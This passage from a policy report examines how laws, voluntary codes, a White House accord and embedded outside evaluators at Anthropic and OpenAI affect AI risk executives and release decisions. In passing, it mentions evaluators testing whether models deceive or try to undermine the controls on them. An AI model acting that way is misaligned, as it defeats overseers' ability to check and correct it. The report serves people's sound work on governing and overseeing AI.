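No AI law or code in force in December 2026 protects a risk executive as fully as these older rules would if combined. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest because it includes a separate monitoring executive and a commitment to adequate resources.

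The Code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company, including leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, and pay that does not encourage excessive risk-taking. A company should remind workers each year how to report concerns, and should not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about severe risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto or require directors to approve that executive's dismissal.

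Signing the Code is one voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to assess and reduce severe risks. A risk executive at a signatory can tell colleagues that an understaffed risk office would weaken the company's defence if the Commission investigated.

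### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safety assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance it uses to make sure people follow the process. The law doesn't require a named officer or give anyone a veto.

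SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework. If the framework rules out a release, the risk executive can tell the chief executive that going ahead would break the law as well as company policy. But the state can impose a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 2% of what a $50 million delay would cost. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

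SB 53's whistleblower protections fit a risk executive's role closely because they cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway, which makes it harder to use another reason as a pretext.

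These rights protect a person who reports a danger, but not necessarily one who refuses to approve a release. The list of protected reports also leaves out those made to outside evaluators such as METR. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would therefore have trouble relying on SB 53 to protect what they told METR, although any warnings they gave to the right people inside the company might be protected.

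New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given a risk executive a strong argument for delaying a release. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the department that regulates CISOs at financial firms will oversee them.

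New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like the one in California's SB 53. New York's general employment law partly makes up for this by protecting workers who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As written, that law may do more than SB 53 to protect an executive who withholds approval. In either state, a court would probably decide the executive's case long after the company had released the model.

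### The agreements on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware keep the Safety and Security Committee under the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but he is not a company director. The company's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security.

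This is the only arrangement of its kind in which a public authority backs a power to stop a release, but the power belongs to part-time directors. The agreements do not require OpenAI to have a head of safety systems or a head of Preparedness, and do not protect the people who hold those jobs. OpenAI could leave both posts empty without reducing the committee's formal power, although the directors would then have fewer people to warn them when to use it.

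| AI rule | Named officer | Power to stop a release | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An executive such as a CRO, or an equivalent arrangement | None | Only for giving information to authorities |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | For reporting certain dangers or violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | None with power over releases | None | None of its own |
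| State agreements with OpenAI | None below the board | Yes, for the SSC | None |
| White House accord | None | None | None |

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed on 29 September 2026, covers AI in general, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers.

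The accord resembles the three lines model, with outsiders added to do much of the internal auditors' work. It provides a basis for the AI risk executive's role, since somebody has to lead the internal team, which reports to directors. But it does not specify how senior that person should be, so a company could comply by appointing a junior manager who writes reports and has no say in deployment decisions.

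On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

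Companies that still need an auditor have four weeks to hire one, which favours evaluators they already know. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore sign a contract on time and release several models before the auditor reported on any of them.

The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The federal task force in charge of the accord has taken a firmer tone. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promised an audit but never arranged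 one might be open to that charge.

Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the recommended practices in place. The accord could make the most difference at companies that have disclosed little about who checks their models, such as Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

### METR inside Anthropic

Two weeks after signing the accord, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the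 consultancy Accenture.

METR's rights improved quickly. Earlier in 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report under terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has given up the veto under the new arrangement. It can still require some redactions.

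Redactions can greatly limit how much of an outside review readers can check. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see METR's estimate but would have to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind it.

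METR published a disagreement with Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's policy calls for closer attention once its models pass an early warning threshold for automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was supposed to have approved the risk report, so the review was a rare outside check on an internal officer's judgement.

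The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it considered. At the usual pace of major releases, a review this slow would come out around the same time as the next model.

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, no legal authority and only the access that Anthropic chooses to allow. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. METR's willingness to publish a disagreement is evidence of some independence, but the objection about power is correct, because a bank supervisor can order the bank to change and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave.

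### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work.

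Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, even though it will test at least one. It isn't taking payment, and can publicly disclose what access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

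Under a further restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. If a safety researcher told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a failed test, for example, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for disclosure periods, which can delay publication.

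Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Within three weeks Apollo was in dispute with OpenAI. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

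The dispute shows that the assessors have little power. Apollo could not make OpenAI widen the assessment, though it could complain in public without its staff losing their jobs. OpenAI's own safety staff would risk much more by doing the same.

### Whether auditors strengthen the officer or replace one

An auditor can make a risk executive more persuasive. Suppose the risk executive and the head of research disagree about the failed tests, and the directors think each is equally likely to be right. If an auditor who judges such questions correctly 80% of the time sides with the risk executive, the directors should think the risk executive is 80% likely to be right. The auditor must have examined the evidence independently, because one who only read the risk executive's memo would add very little.

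Auditors can also report problems to directors without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. If an auditor privately asked the risk executive which objections the company had overruled, and told the committee before each release, the company would find it much harder to settle those disputes without the directors' knowledge.

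But a company could use auditors as a reason to weaken its risk office. A chief executive who has paid for an outside assessment, or supplied the computing power for one, may ask why a large internal team should repeat the tests. If the auditor concluded in March that the company's controls were sound, the head of research can cite that conclusion against the risk executive in June, even if a new model has failed tests that the auditor never saw. Researchers may also check their own work less carefully if they expect both the risk office and an auditor to check it, which is the licensing effect that Pernell and colleagues proposed for banks.

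Auditors are poor substitutes for an internal officer because they are rarely present when the company makes a decision. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while a risk executive can follow a model from its first training run to its release. Auditors also depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look, so they would soon ask worse questions if a developer dismissed its strictest safety staff.

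Financial auditing suggests that outside oversight and internal executives can support each other. American listed companies must include an outside auditor's opinion in their annual accounts, and their finance chiefs and chief executives must still personally certify those accounts. A finance chief under pressure to approve a misleading figure can answer that the auditor would not accept it. This works because the company can't properly file its accounts without the auditor's opinion, and because accountants have agreed on rules for judging the figures. No AI developer yet needs an auditor's opinion before it releases a model, and the companies will set their own minimum standards, which are due in January 2027.
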